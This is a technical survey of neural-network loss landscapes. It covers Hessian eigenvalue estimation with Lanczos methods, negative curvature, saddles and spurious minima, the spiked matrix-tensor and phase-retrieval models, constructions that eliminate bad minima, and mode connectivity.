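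Long runs take a lot of memory because of rounding errors. In exact arithmetic, a program could discard all but the last few vectors, but rounding gradually makes the vectors stop being perpendicular. The method then finds the same eigenvalue several times. Granziol (2025), in *HessFormer*, saw several of these "ghost" eigenvalues within 25 steps on a model with 1.5 billion weights, and recommended fewer than 20 steps when there isn't enough memory to store every vector. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, stored every vector and repeatedly removed the overlaps between them, which let them run 1,200 steps on a language model with 150 million weights. The vectors took about 750 gigabytes across 16 GPUs.

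### Estimating the whole spectrum

Stochastic Lanczos quadrature uses the same run to estimate how many eigenvalues lie in each range. On average, a random starting vector has 1/p of its squared length along each eigenvector of H. The squared first entry of each eigenvector of T is the weight of the matching Ritz value. The weights add to 1, and each approximates the share of H's eigenvalues near its Ritz value. Averaging over several starting vectors reduces the noise, although Meterez and colleagues found one was enough. *WinQ* (2026) applies the method to language models during training with heavily rounded weights.

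The estimate is least reliable near zero, where most of the eigenvalues are. Meterez and colleagues give a rule of thumb that m steps resolve eigenvalues down to about 1/m² of the largest. This limit is less than a millionth of the largest eigenvalue for the 1,200 steps they used, but a hundredth for ten steps. Their error bands were wider for a Hessian with negative eigenvalues, because the method has to resolve both ends of the spectrum before it reaches the middle.

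Some researchers ignore eigenvalues close to zero. Podorozhny (2026), in *Loss Landscape Features That Make Adam Stall*, counts an eigenvalue as negative only if it is below −0.001 times the largest one. This cutoff keeps estimation noise out of the count, and multiplying the loss by a positive constant does not change the result.

But the cutoff can also miss a genuine saddle. Arjevani and Field proved that the family of critical points with one reversed neuron and two extra student neurons consists of saddles for large d. At d = 1,000, the largest eigenvalue at such a point is about 250, so the cutoff is about −0.25. The point has at least 998 descent directions, but their eigenvalue is only about −0.12, so Podorozhny's rule would count none of them.

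### Why negative eigenvalues shrink as the fit improves

The chain rule splits the Hessian into two parts. For the squared loss, with f the network's output and e its error on an input,

H = E[∇f ∇fᵀ] + E[e ∇²f].

The term E[∇f ∇fᵀ] is the Gauss-Newton matrix. Its curvature in a direction u is E[(∇f·u)²], the average of a square, so it is never negative. The Gauss-Newton matrix for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, also has no negative eigenvalues, because cross-entropy is convex in the network's outputs. Any negative curvature must therefore come from the remaining term, the residual part, in which the errors multiply the second derivatives of the output. In the teacher-student setting, the matrices H′ make up the residual part, and the ½I terms belong to the Gauss-Newton matrix.

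The smallest eigenvalue of H cannot be further below zero than the size of the residual part. For the squared loss, this size is at most √(2L) times a number that depends on how strongly the network's output curves. If that number stays bounded, any negative eigenvalues must shrink to zero as the loss L goes to zero. Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026) proved in *Depth, Not Data* that this happens in deep linear networks with idealised data and starting weights. In these networks, the loss falls exponentially and the residual part falls at half the rate, as the square root implies.

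We can see how fast the negative eigenvalues shrink in a network with two weights, v and w, and output vw. The loss is ½(vw − 1)² if the target is 1 and ½(vw)² if it is 0. The table gives the smallest Hessian eigenvalue at points near a global minimum.

| Loss | Target 1, with v = w and vw slightly above 1 | Target 0, with w = 1 and v slightly above 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | −0.1 | −0.029 |
| 0.00005 | −0.01 | −0.0003 |

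With target 1, the global minima form a curve. At the table's points, which lie just inside the curve's bend, the smallest eigenvalue is exactly minus the error, and its magnitude falls only tenfold when the loss falls a hundredfold. With target 0, the minima form two straight lines, and the eigenvalue's magnitude falls about as fast as the loss.

*How noise affects the Hessian spectrum in overparameterized neural networks* (2019) also treats the set of minima as straight. Its theoretical model predicts that the negative eigenvalues are, on average, proportional to the training loss, and an experiment found a linear relationship between the loss and the sum of the negative eigenvalues.

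None of the points in the table is a saddle, and neither is the earlier example, the point (0.1, 0.1) of x²y². A well-fitted network with a few slightly negative eigenvalues may also be near a minimum rather than exactly at one.

At a spurious minimum the errors are not zero, so the residual part of the Hessian can have clearly negative eigenvalues, as H′ does at the six-neuron minimum. The Gauss-Newton part outweighs them until a neuron is split.

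### Early measurements

In *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (2014), Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues argued that saddle points, not bad local minima, are the main obstacle to training large networks. High-loss plateaus surround the saddles and can look like local minima. The researchers searched small networks for critical points and computed the index of each one, which is the share of its Hessian eigenvalues that are negative. Critical points with higher loss had a higher index. This suggests that a critical point with a high loss would nearly always have many directions in which the loss decreases.

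They also proposed a "saddle-free" version of Newton's method for training. Newton's method divides the gradient's component along each eigenvector by the eigenvalue, so it steps uphill along eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues. The saddle-free version divides by the eigenvalue's absolute value, so it steps downhill along every eigenvector.

Researchers have computed exact Hessian spectra for networks small enough to make this feasible. In *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning: Singularity and Beyond*, Sagun, Bottou and LeCun (2016) trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer on 1,000 images of handwritten digits. A network with ten hidden neurons had 7,960 weights. After training, the Hessian was extremely close to singular, meaning that a great many of its eigenvalues were near zero, and adding hidden neurons increased their number.

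Sagun and colleagues (2017) and Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019) found that small negative eigenvalues remain even when the training loss is small. Ghorbani and colleagues were among the first to apply stochastic Lanczos quadrature to neural networks. In image classifiers, this method typically showed a bulk of eigenvalues near zero and about as many large outliers as there were classes.

Alain and colleagues asked whether an optimiser can use negative curvature. They trained their classifier on handwritten digits using RMSProp, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, and computed the most positive and most negative eigenvalues during training. The directions of largest positive curvature were stable over thousands of steps, but the direction of most negative curvature was not. The eigenvector for the most negative eigenvalue at step 2,500 had positive curvature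 at many other times in training.

They then moved along each eigenvector separately and recorded how far the loss could fall. For positive eigenvalues λ, the best step was close to 1/λ, as expected for a quadratic loss. For negative eigenvalues, the best step had no clear relation to the eigenvalue and was much larger than the 1/|λ| that Dauphin and colleagues had recommended. The quadratic approximation also became inaccurate at much shorter distances in these directions.

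The largest possible reductions in loss per direction were along negative eigenvectors, and they stayed about the same throughout training, while the reductions along positive eigenvectors shrank. The positive directions still offered a larger total reduction because there were many more of them. Alain and colleagues concluded that current optimisers make poor use of negative curvature.

These results leave out over 99.99% of the eigenvalues, since the software returned only the largest in absolute value. They also come mainly from one network and one dataset. It is unclear how much of the unused gain an optimiser could achieve, because the direction it would have to find keeps changing. Alain and colleagues suggested tracking the eigenvector with the lowest eigenvalue during training, but did not try it.

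### Points that only look critical

Dauphin and colleagues' conclusion depends on whether the points they found were critical. A Newton-type search solves Hp = −g, where H is the Hessian, for the step p that should bring the gradient g to zero. Another approach minimises ½‖g‖², whose gradient is Hg. Both can stall where Hg = 0, which holds at every critical point but also wherever a nonzero g lies in the kernel of H, the set of vectors that H multiplies to zero. Frye, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses*, call points of the second kind gradient-flat.

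They illustrate the problem with the function

f(x, y) = ¼x⁴ − 3x² + 9x + 0.9y⁴ + 5y² + 40.

The only critical point of f is the minimum at (−3, 0), where f is 6.25. At (√2, 0), f is about 47.7 and its gradient is about (3.3, 0), so a small step towards smaller x lowers f. The Hessian is positive semidefinite there, with eigenvalues 0 and 10, so someone who looked only at the eigenvalues might mistake the point for a minimum with one flat direction. Searches that start nearby can end at this point because the length of the gradient has a local minimum there.

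To see how often this happens in networks, Frye and colleagues first tested a Newton-type method on a linear network, where formulas give the true critical points. The method found these points, reaching squared gradients below 10⁻³⁰. But when they accepted points with a squared gradient as large as 0.01, the measured relation between loss and index was badly wrong.

They then made 100 runs on a small nonlinear network with two hidden layers, trained to reproduce 10,000 images of digits shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels. Only 14 runs brought the squared gradient below 10⁻¹⁰, their threshold for a critical point. Another 28 ended in gradient-flat regions, and the remaining 58 ended at neither. In 99 of the runs, at least half the gradient lay in the Hessian's kernel at some stage.

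The most gradient-flat points from these runs reproduced the 2014 pattern, in which the index rises with the loss. The few approximately critical points did not fit it. They all had the same loss as a network with every weight set to zero, and a low but nonzero index. Since the rising curve appears even when most of the points are not critical, it is poor evidence about critical points. One reason it appears may be that, by the Gauss-Newton split, smaller errors reduce the negative part of the Hessian at any point, critical or not.

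This does not prove that Dauphin and colleagues were wrong, and nobody can check because they did not report how small the gradient was at their points. But Frye and colleagues noted that the saddle-free method appeared to stop with a gradient of length about 1, only ten times smaller than during training.

Ordinary training does not reach critical points either. In the 4 × 4 digit experiment, the squared gradient during training stayed between 10⁻⁴ and 50, at least a million times the threshold. Podorozhny measures where the gradient points by starting the Lanczos method from the gradient instead of a random vector. The resulting weights give the share of the gradient's squared length at each level of curvature. Midway through training a network to represent a shape, 69% of the squared length was in directions with curvature below 0.1% of the maximum. That share fell back to zero by the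 end, after the optimiser had made progress in those directions.

A negative eigenvalue at a point that is not critical still rules out local minima nearby. If the smallest eigenvalue is −μ and the third derivatives nearby are at most B, then the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue at every point closer than μ/B, so none of those points is a local minimum. In large networks, however, B is unknown and may be very large, which would make this distance tiny.

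### Language models

Recent work has estimated Hessian spectra for language models with up to about 120 billion weights, but with very few Lanczos steps. The table lists what Granziol, and later Granziol and Juarev, found.

| Model | Text used for the loss | Lanczos steps | Negative eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 12 billion weights | Its own training data | 20 | Disappear with a larger sample |
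| Pythia, 12 billion weights | Wikipedia | 20 | Large, and remain with a larger sample |
| DeepSeek's distilled Llama, 70 billion | Wikitext | 10 | Down to −82,222 (largest positive 21,408) |
| DeepSeek's distilled Llama, 70 billion | News | 10 | Down to −72,160 (largest positive 23,686) |
| OpenAI's open-weight model, 120 billion | Wikitext | 10 | Extremely large |

The weights of the Ritz values suggest that very few directions have negative curvature. On Wikitext, the six negative Ritz values of the 70-billion-parameter model have a combined weight of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, or around 22 eigenvalues out of 70 billion. Two of the six are close together, at −82,222 and −81,375, and one may be a ghost copy of the other, because the run did not correct the loss of perpendicularity.

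Granziol found these values strange because they imply that a small move could sharply lower the loss of a fully trained model. That estimate holds only very close to the current weights. With a curvature of −82,222, a step of length 0.01 would lower the loss by about 4.1 if the loss were quadratic. The loss cannot fall below zero, and the 150-million-weight model that Meterez and colleagues trained levels off near 2.5, so a drop of this size is implausible. The curvature must weaken well before such a step ends, as Alain and colleagues saw in their small classifier.

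The Pythia results point to a simpler explanation, that the negative eigenvalues depend on the text used to compute the Hessian. Training lowers the loss on the training data. On other text, the same weights are not near a critical point and the errors are larger, so large negative eigenvalues are expected. On a small sample of the training data, some can also come from sampling noise, which spreads the spectrum in both directions. Granziol and Juarev attribute the negative eigenvalues of the 120-billion-parameter model to text it has not memorised, but they call the plot only indicative because they do not know what data OpenAI used.

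Other studies remove negative eigenvalues before they use the spectrum. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) uses a bound that includes the square root of the Hessian, which requires a positive semidefinite matrix. The calculation therefore adds the size of the most negative eigenvalue to every eigenvalue. This safely gives an upper bound, but the shifted eigenvalues no longer show which ones were negative.

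Meterez and colleagues give the most detailed results, from a much smaller model that they trained on 3 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They found negative eigenvalues both in the ordinary Hessian and in a version rescaled to match their optimiser, Adam, which divides each weight's step by a running measure of its recent gradients. In the rescaled Hessian, the negative eigenvalues were as large in magnitude as the positive ones when each training step used 64 sequences, and significantly larger when it used 1,024.

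Almost all of this negative curvature was in one type of layer, the one that feeds each block's feed-forward neurons. Meterez and colleagues suspect the cause is neurons that are almost never active. These neurons' recent gradients are close to zero, so Adam divides by a tiny number and magnifies any curvature there. Rescaling the weights can change the size of the eigenvalues but not how many are negative, so the size of the negative eigenvalues here may reflect the optimiser more than the loss.

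They also tested how well training can be predicted without negative curvature. At ten checkpoints, they replaced the loss with a quadratic built from the gradient and the Gauss-Newton matrix, and continued training on it. From the checkpoints at 10% and 20% of training, the quadratic predicted the fall in the loss to within 10% for at most 0.3% of the training budget. From the checkpoints at 90% and 100%, it stayed that accurate for 5.8% to 10% of the budget, and 10% was the longest period they tested.

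So negative curvature seems to matter little late in training, at least over such periods. The quadratic's early failures do not show that negative curvature matters at the start, because the quadratic also leaves out the residual part's positive curvature and all higher derivatives.

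## Can curvature predict where gradient descent will end up?

Curvature can only partly predict where gradient descent will end up. The Hessian at a minimum shows whether gradient descent would stay there, but not how many starting points lead to it. In some models, the Hessian along the training path predicts success, because a negative eigenvalue appears whose eigenvector points towards the solution. But training can be very slow even when the loss has no spurious minima.

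### Why eigenvalues don't give the size of a basin

At Safran and Shamir's spurious minimum with six student neurons, the bounds on the eigenvalues and third derivatives guarantee that the loss is higher than at the minimum only out to a distance of about 0.00024. With Xavier initialisation, the probability of starting that close to any of the minimum's 4,320 copies is below 10⁻¹⁴⁰. But 0.3% of runs ended at one of these copies, so nearly all of the basin of attraction lies outside the region these bounds describe.

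Comparing Hessian eigenvalues also doesn't show which minima gradient descent is more likely to reach. The hidden minima of the ReLU model have almost the same spectrum as the spurious minima that training often reaches.

### Training that succeeds among spurious minima

Sometimes the basins that matter belong to a small group of critical points, and the Hessian at those points decides the outcome. Sarao Mannelli, Biroli and colleagues (2019), in *Who is Afraid of Big Bad Minima?*, found this in the spiked matrix-tensor model. The task is to recover a hidden vector, the signal, from a noisy matrix and a noisy tensor (an array with three or more indices) that are both built from it. With a three-index tensor and its noise variance set to 1, the loss is

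R(w) − ½sm² − ⅓m³,

where R is a random function that comes from the noise, m is the overlap between the estimate w and the signal, and s is the inverse of the matrix's noise variance. The estimate stays on a sphere, and a random start has an overlap close to zero when the dimension d is large.

Up to a positive factor, the Hessian at a critical point with m = 0 is

W + tI − θuuᵀ.

W is a random symmetric matrix whose eigenvalues fill the range from −2 to 2. The number t is larger at critical points with lower loss, and u points towards the signal. The signal term has strength θ = s/√(2 + s).

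The signal term lowers the curvature along u by θ, but W already has eigenvalues down to −2 in directions unrelated to the signal. If θ is at most 1, the signal term leaves the range of eigenvalues unchanged as d grows. If θ is above 1, one eigenvalue separates from the rest, at

t − θ − 1/θ,

and its eigenvector has a squared overlap of 1 − 1/θ² with u. This change is the BBP transition, named after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché.

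Gradient flow from a random start first descends to critical points with t = 2, which physicists call threshold states. Their lowest eigenvalue, apart from the separated one, is zero. They are the most numerous and the flattest minima, and Sarao Mannelli and colleagues argued that they therefore have the largest basins. At t = 2, the separated eigenvalue is −(θ − 1)²/θ, so it is negative as soon as it appears. The threshold states then become saddles with a single descent direction, which points towards the signal. Minima with lower loss have a larger t and stay minima until θ + 1/θ exceeds t.

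Training should therefore start to succeed at θ = 1, which corresponds to s = 2. The table gives the predictions for the four values of s that Sarao Mannelli and colleagues examined. The eigenvalues include the positive factor.

| s | θ | Smallest eigenvalue at threshold states | Spurious minima with m = 0 | Gradient flow ends at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.80 | 0 | yes | threshold states |
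| 1.9 | 0.96 | 0 | yes | threshold states |
| 2.3 | 1.11 | −0.022 | yes | global minimum |
| 2.7 | 1.25 | −0.105 | none | global minimum |

At s = 2.3 there are exponentially many spurious minima, but gradient flow still reaches the global minimum. The loss levels off near its value at the threshold states, then falls again as the estimate moves along the direction of negative curvature. The other spurious minima don't prevent this because the probability that a random start lies in one of their basins goes to zero as d grows. This need not hold in low dimensions. In the ReLU examples with 6 to 20 inputs, a fixed share of random starts ends at spurious minima.

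A separate calculation from the equations of motion gives the same threshold. Near this threshold, a small overlap grows at the rate s − √(2 + s), which changes sign at s = 2. Earlier numerical estimates agree, but the threshold has not been rigorously proved. It is also specific to gradient flow, and approximate message passing, an algorithm designed for such recovery problems, needs only s > 1.

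### Curvature at the start and during training

The threshold states come late in training. The Hessian can also contain information about the signal at the start, and lose it on the way down. Bonnaire, Biroli and Cammarota (2024), in *From Zero to Hero*, followed the Hessian through training for phase retrieval, the problem of recovering a vector w* from the sizes, but not the signs, of its inner products with known inputs. This is a teacher-student problem with one neuron on each side. For an input x, let y = w*·x and ŷ = w·x. The loss adds up

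(y² − ŷ²)² / (1 + y²)

over the examples, and w stays on a sphere.

With unlimited data, this loss would depend only on the overlap m between w and w*. At a random start, where m is near zero, it would curve downwards towards w* and −w* and be flat in every other direction. With M examples in d dimensions, sampling noise spreads the flat directions' eigenvalues around zero. The eigenvalue along w* grows in magnitude in proportion to α = M/d, while the spread grows roughly like √α, so this eigenvalue separates from the others once α is large enough.

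For this loss, the lowest eigenvalue's eigenvector at a random start begins to overlap clearly with the signal at α = 1.13. Counting negative eigenvalues would not reveal this transition, because there are many at a random start whatever α is.

As training proceeds, the weights become correlated with the data and the signal's eigenvalue moves back among the others. At α ≈ 5.05, it disappears after a gradient-flow time of about 3. The threshold states also have a negative eigenvalue whose eigenvector points towards the signal, but only above α = 6.55 (a second approximate method gives 6.9).

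| Examples per dimension | Random start | Threshold states | Gradient flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.13 | no direction towards the signal | minima | fails |
| 1.13 to 6.55 | descent direction towards the signal | minima | fails |
| Above 6.55 | descent direction towards the signal | saddles | succeeds |

Gradient flow fails in the middle case because the descent direction disappears before the overlap becomes large. The overlap starts at about 1/√d and grows exponentially, so it needs time proportional to log d to become large.

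But log d grows so slowly that this limit is a poor guide to real problems. Going from d = 2,048 to about four million only doubles the time needed. In a run with d = 2,048 and α = 3.1, the overlap grew to about 0.4 by the time the loss levelled off. The Hessian then still had a negative eigenvalue towards the signal, and training went on to recover the signal. In experiments with d = 512, 1,024 and 2,048, random starts succeeded well below 6.55.

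Two other experiments support this explanation. In one, Bonnaire and colleagues kept the overlap at zero for the first 60,000 steps so that training could not use the early descent direction. The α needed for success then rose to about 5.5, though it remains unexplained why it did not reach 6.55. In the other, they started training at the eigenvector with the lowest eigenvalue of the initial Hessian. These runs recovered the signal when α was about 2.14 or higher, and ended at points with only a partial overlap when α was between 1.13 and 2.14.

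Negative curvature early in training can predict success even when the points where training would otherwise stop are minima. But we can confirm that an eigenvector points towards the signal only if we know the signal, and nobody knows it for a network trained on real data.

### Does a wider student start with more useful curvature?

Curvature usually predicts where gradient descent will end up. In *Overparametrization Bends the Landscape*, Annesi, Bocchi and Cammarota (2026) extended the curvature calculation at random starting points to networks with n student and k teacher neurons. Each neuron outputs the square of the inner product between its weights and the input. Their loss divides each squared error by the teacher's output plus a positive constant.

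In the limit of very wide students, with the input dimension still much larger than n, the initial Hessian has an eigenvector that overlaps with the signal once the number of examples per dimension exceeds

k(a + 1)/2.

For one teacher neuron and a = 1, this value is 1, slightly below the 1.13 for a single student neuron. As a approaches zero, it falls to k/2, which equals the weak-recovery threshold, the point at which there is enough data to learn anything about the teacher. In that limit, simply computing an eigenvector at a random start needs no more data than the best possible method.

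Adding neurons can also raise the threshold slightly, near the width at which the eigenvector's overlap with the signal begins to jump at the transition instead of growing gradually from zero. After this change, the density of the other eigenvalues fades out so gradually at the lower end of their range that a Hessian of moderate size has none near the end. The gap is of order 1/log d, compared with d^(−2/3) when the overlap grows gradually, or about 0.14 compared with 0.01 at d = 1,000. The signal's eigenvalue can therefore stand out with less data than the infinite-d theory requires. An estimate of this lower threshold fell steadily as the student got wider, so extra neurons should help in practice.

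These results cover only the start of training. Annesi and colleagues leave open how width affects the threshold states, which also influence where training ends. Extra neurons do help training in ReLU networks. Huang (2026) found in *Mean-Field Analysis of Loss Landscapes in Overparameterized Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* that extra neurons also help with 20 teacher neurons.

### Removing every bad minimum with one neuron

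Other researchers tried to make the spurious minima disappear altogether. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Adding One Neuron Can Eliminate All Bad Local Minima*, proved that one special neuron is enough for any network that classifies examples into two classes, provided that the loss is a smooth hinge-type function and the network can classify all the data correctly. They add

a exp(w·x + b)

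to the network's output and a penalty ½λa² to the loss, where a, b and w are trainable and λ is positive.

The proof starts with the derivatives with respect to a and b. Let S be the sum over examples of exp(w·x + b) times the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output. The derivative with respect to a is S + λa, and the derivative with respect to b is aS. Both are zero only if a = 0 and S = 0, so the added neuron has no effect at any critical point.

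When a = 0, changing w and b slightly does not change the loss. If the point is a local minimum, the nearby points reached this way must therefore be local minima too, and S must be zero at all of them. This requires the derivative of the loss to be zero at every distinct input, which means the original network already fits the data.

Kawaguchi and Kaelbling (2019), in *Elimination of All Bad Local Minima in Deep Learning*, extended the theorem to any differentiable convex loss and any dataset, with one added neuron per output. They also pointed out that training can fail by pushing a, b and w towards infinity. This may happen when the original weights are not at a global minimum, because the new loss then has no local minimum in these parameters.

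In one of Kawaguchi and Kaelbling's examples, the network outputs 2 for a single input whose target is 1. The added neuron can correct the output by −1, using a tiny negative a and a huge b. As b grows, the penalty shrinks and the total loss approaches zero, but the original network still outputs 2. They suggest watching the size of the added parameters during training to detect this.

A simpler construction shows how little the theorem implies about training. Sohl-Dickstein and Kawaguchi (2019), in *Eliminating All Bad Local Minima from Loss Landscapes*, replaced a loss L whose lowest value is zero with

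L(1 + (a exp(b) − 1)²) + λa².

This version needs no added neuron and works for any such loss, whether or not it comes from a neural network. Wherever L is positive, increasing b and adjusting a lowers the new loss, so no point with positive L is a local minimum.

But the original weights affect the new loss only through L, which is multiplied by a positive number. Gradient flow therefore moves them along the same path as before, only faster. At the spurious minimum with six student neurons, the weights would stay in place, with L = 0.025, while b increased forever. Although the modified loss has no spurious minima, training is exactly as likely to end with a bad network as before. Sohl-Dickstein and Kawaguchi left readers to judge whether removing minima this way is "trivial, deep, or both".

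### Spurious valleys

The modified loss still has the trap, but the trap's lowest point is now at infinity. Venturi, Bandeira and Bruna's definition of a spurious valley covers such traps. The sublevel set for a level c contains all weights with a loss of at most c, and a spurious valley is a connected component of a sublevel set that contains no global minimum.

Every strict spurious minimum lies in a spurious valley because the loss is higher at every nearby point, but a spurious minimum with flat directions does not always lie in one.

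Sohl-Dickstein and Kawaguchi's construction leaves every spurious valley in place. The modified loss is never below L, so if every path from a point to a global minimum rises above some level c under L, every such path also rises above c under the modified loss.

Some wide networks have no bad local valleys. *On the loss landscape of a class of deep neural networks* (2018) describes a class of them, trained with the cross-entropy loss, for which, from any weights, some continuous path brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero without ever raising it.

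Gradient descent won't necessarily follow such a path. As in the ReLU example with a split neuron, a path out of a bad minimum can begin with a flat stretch, where the gradient is zero.

### Low-loss paths between minima

The Hessians at two minima also do not determine whether the minima belong to the same valley, because that depends on the loss along the paths between them. For example, the two-weight loss ½(vw − 1)² is zero at (1, 1) and at (−1, −1), and the Hessian eigenvalues are 2 and 0 at both points. From (1, 1) we can reach (2, ½) without raising the loss, by increasing v and decreasing w so that vw stays equal to 1. But every path from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) crosses v = 0, where the loss is ½.

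Adding a second neuron removes this barrier, as it does for the ReLU student, because the second neuron can take over while the first passes through zero.

The loss is usually high on the straight line between two large networks trained from different random starts, but researchers have found curved paths between them along which it stays low. This is called mode connectivity.

Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, trained ten copies of each image classifier design and searched for the path between pairs of copies whose highest loss was as low as possible. They used the string method, adding points to the path wherever the loss between neighbouring points was too high. The training loss stayed almost constant along the paths, and the test error rose slightly. In the larger designs, at most 70% of the images that two copies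 misclassified were the same, so the endpoints were not simply the same network with rescaled weights.

Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, independently found that two straight segments joined at one bend are enough to connect two trained networks while keeping the loss low. To find the bend, they repeatedly picked a random point on the path and moved the bend to lower the loss there. On the direct line between two networks, the test error peaked at 90%, 80% and 66% for three architectures. The task had ten classes, so 90% is no better than guessing.

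Such paths are not unique. For one pair of networks 50 apart in weight space, two searches found paths whose bends were 29.6 apart. In *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021) found multidimensional low-loss regions that connect many trained networks.

These experiments concern the minima that training finds, which already have a low loss. They provide no evidence about bad minima that training misses.

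Theory can describe the whole loss landscape, but only for very wide networks. According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026), Nguyen proved that every sublevel set of the loss is connected in sufficiently wide deep networks with piecewise linear activations such as ReLU. These networks have no spurious valleys, because any sublevel set that contains a global minimum is a single piece.

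### A benign landscape that is hard to train on

Even without spurious valleys, gradient descent may need an impractical number of steps. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) proved in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* that tree tensor networks have both properties. These networks generalise deep linear networks. Their layers form a tree instead of a chain, and each node combines its inputs through a function that is linear in each input separately, such as the product xy. Unlike linear networks, tree tensor networks can compute logical formulas in which each variable appears once.

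One such formula is the parity of a set of input bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Suppose we know that the labels are a parity but not which bits it uses. If we guess the wrong set, our guess agrees with the labels on exactly half of all inputs, whether we have one bit wrong or nearly all of them, so the average error gives no hint about which bits to change. Kearns proved that a method that uses only such averages, with limited precision, cannot learn every parity in a number of steps polynomial in the number of bits. Gradient descent on the population loss is a method of this kind.

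For networks that can represent the target exactly, Furman and colleagues proved that any weights with positive loss are connected to weights with lower loss by a path along which the loss never increases. They also proved that a local minimum is global if its weights have the smallest norm among all weights that give the same output. Gradient flow preserves this smallest-norm property.

The difficulty may come from very flat saddles. Furman and colleagues considered a network for the parity of all q input bits, where q is a power of two and at least four. Setting every weight to ½ gives a saddle, and moving a small distance r from it can lower the loss by at most a constant times r^(q/2+1). For 32 bits, this bound is proportional to r¹⁷. The saddle is non-strict, meaning its Hessian has no negative eigenvalue, because a negative eigenvalue would let the loss fall in proportion to r².

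Furman and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that saddles like this explain why some targets are hard to learn. Kearns's theorem is about learning an unknown parity, while the saddle belongs to one particular parity. Furman and colleagues also did not show that training passes near that saddle. The theorem covers only the worst case, and many other targets may be easy to learn.
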